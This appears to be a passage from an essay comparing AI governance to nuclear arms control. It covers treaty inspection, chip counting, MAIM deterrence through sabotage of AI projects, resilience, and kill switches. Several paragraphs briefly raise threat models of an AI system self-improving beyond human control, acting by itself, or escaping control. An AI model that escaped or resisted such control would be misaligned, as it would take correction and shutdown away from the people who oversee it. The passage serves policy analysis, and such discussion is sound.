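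Inspection was one of the hardest problems in 1946, and it could be just as hard for AI. An inspector who examines a system closely enough to judge its dangers may learn how to build one like it. Information can also spread when officials are trying to contain it. In August 1945 General Groves supported publishing an official account of the Manhattan Project, partly to mark the limit of what people could safely reveal. The Soviet secret police had the account translated and printed 30,000 copies, and the account helped the Soviet project.

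Inspectors could instead count the specialised chips used to train AI. One of the studies in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* argues that this could make checking an AI treaty about as manageable as checking nuclear treaties, if people develop the methods in advance. Counting chips exposes fewer secrets than examining the system closely, but inspectors also learn less about what the system can do.

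Zaidi and Dafoe point out another difference, which may be the most serious obstacle to a lasting agreement. Once a state has nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike, additional weapons add little, as Brodie saw, so the state can accept a cap without losing much. Nobody has found a comparable level of AI beyond which further progress stops being useful, so a government that accepts a cap on AI may be giving up a great deal.

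Another study in the same review argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. It argues that a similar bargain over AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable situation would look like. If that's right, governments may be unable to reach a bargain until the danger is large. The most useful early work would then be developing tests and inspection methods, so that they are ready when governments want them.

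### Institutions that have to last

If nuclear danger returns every year, the lesson for AI is to keep reducing the danger, because no single success will end it. If AI carried a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year for fifty years, the chance of avoiding one would be 60.5 percent. A pause that removed the risk for one year would raise this to 61.1 percent, but an institution that halved the risk every year would raise it to 78 percent. These numbers are illustrative and assume that the danger is spread over many separate occasions. If most of it lies in one moment, such as the first time a system improves itself beyond human control, a year's pause just before that moment could reduce the danger more than decades of inspections afterwards.

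Guterres takes a hopeful lesson from nuclear energy. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he groups it with aviation and medicine as technologies that people trust because governments held their makers to account. Several studies in the 2025 review propose similar rules for AI, which would require developers to show that certain risks were below a set limit and to report accidents and near misses. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he also wants countries to be more open about near misses so they can learn from one another.

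The history of nuclear weapons supports him on near misses, mainly by showing the dangers of secrecy. Three years before Goldsboro, the Joint Chiefs called the danger of an accidental explosion negligible, and no outsider could correct them. But a nuclear power station's owner wants it to run safely and can tolerate closing it for a month. Governments accept much less outside control over their weapons. Rules modelled on those for nuclear power should therefore work better for an AI system that handles insurance claims than for one that a government considers essential to its security.

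Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence instead. Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that had it alone might dominate the others, and any state that lost control of it would endanger them all. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to building it, through covert action, cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, bombing its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes the situation between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they want governments to tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what is happening inside them.

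For MAIM to work like nuclear deterrence, the threat has to be believable and frightening enough. A saboteur would have to discover the project, act in time and succeed. With an 80 percent chance of each, the sabotage would work only about half the time. Brodie argued that a fair chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack, but he was writing about a government that might lose its cities. Under MAIM, a government whose AI project is sabotaged may lose only some computers, and it can try again.

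*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a different objection, that sabotage could lead to further military escalation, and that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain. It calls this a "dangerously unstable situation". The objection is strong because protection has opposite effects in the two cases. Nuclear deterrence became safer when missiles moved into submarines and silos, since neither side then had to fire first. MAIM depends on data centres staying vulnerable, yet every government has a reason to protect its own.

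The history of the late 1940s adds to the worry. Zaidi and Dafoe think the United States didn't attack the Soviet bomb programme partly because Americans were tired of war, and partly because it had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and poor information about where to drop them. A large data centre is hard to hide, and modern air forces are far more accurate, so fewer practical obstacles would hold back a worried president. MAIM may well describe what governments will be tempted to do, but it is much less convincing as a plan for keeping the peace for decades.

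Governments can also make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm and recover from it. Unlike MAIM, this doesn't require anyone to guess which rival is close to superintelligence. Resilience did little against the bomb, because no shelter programme could have saved a city from a direct hit. It should do more against many of the harms from AI. After an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham said the attackers seemed to have used AI tools, and he ordered a review of every British government department's cyber defences. Departments can repair the damage from such attacks and strengthen their defences against the next one. But resilience takes years to build, so the case for relying on it is much weaker if AI can improve itself as fast as Burnham fears.

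If the nuclear danger continues, AI could also make it worse directly, whether or not the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons holds. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI might find submarines and mobile missile launchers that are now hard to locate, which would undo some of the protection that secure forces provided after 1960. Guterres calls the use of AI in nuclear command systems "a recipe for catastrophe" and wants only humans to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Savitsky calmed down on B-59 because a colleague had a few minutes to talk to him, and faster systems could leave no time for such a conversation.

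### How AI differs from the bomb

Almost everyone who heard Einstein's warnings had already heard of Hiroshima. Nobody has seen AI destroy a city, so governments find it harder to agree on how dangerous AI is, and sceptics have more reason to ask for evidence. This makes early agreement less likely and gives some support to Torres. But Hiroshima showed only that one bomb could destroy a city. The claim that many bombs could kill everyone was always an extrapolation, and in that respect it resembles the warnings that AI could cause extinction.

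A bomb also does nothing until somebody uses it or has an accident with it. Fear of retaliation, the non-use taboo and Arkhipov's good sense restrained people, but they wouldn't necessarily restrain an AI system that acts by itself. More than eighty years without nuclear war therefore offer little reassurance about that danger. At the summit in Barbados, Guterres spoke of systems that behave in ways their developers didn't always anticipate. However, people can sometimes correct or switch off an AI system that misbehaves, while nobody can recall a launched missile. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants every country that buys access to an advanced model to have a "kill switch" for it.

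Physical materials gave governments some control over the bomb. Uranium ore is common, but turning it into bomb material takes large plants that inspectors can look for. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques using specific, unevenly distributed materials. Hendrycks and colleagues think advanced chips could play the role uranium once did, and the case for control is stronger because few companies make them. But chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive. A trained model is also a file of numbers, called weights, and unlike a bomb, it can be copied by anyone who steals or downloads it. Controlling chips is therefore most useful before a model exists and much less useful once its weights are public.

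Governments owned nuclear technology from the beginning, whereas private companies build most advanced AI. This makes a treaty harder to negotiate, because the people who know the most and have the most to lose aren't diplomats, and *Silicon Sovereigns* notes that the United Nations is often badly suited to including them. Guterres thinks power is passing from states to a few companies and that the institutions founded after the Second World War aren't equipped for this. But a government can regulate its own companies by ordinary law, without a rival's permission. American and Chinese legislators can each do this, whereas Truman could not have passed a law that bound Stalin's laboratories. National rules could therefore achieve more for AI than they could for the bomb, at least until companies or governments start to worry that a competitor with looser rules will overtake them.

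More than a billion people use AI, whereas atomic bombs were useful almost only to governments. A ban on the most advanced models would take away benefits that people already enjoy or expect, so the public is less likely to support one than it was to support a ban on nuclear tests. Wide use also gives far more people the chance to do harm, but it helps developers learn from failures. They can study millions of small failures before a large one occurs, while Lundgren and Hellman had to estimate the risk of nuclear war from a handful of crises. The small failures will be useful evidence only if the large one has similar causes, and a system capable enough to escape human control might fail in ways that weaker ones never did.
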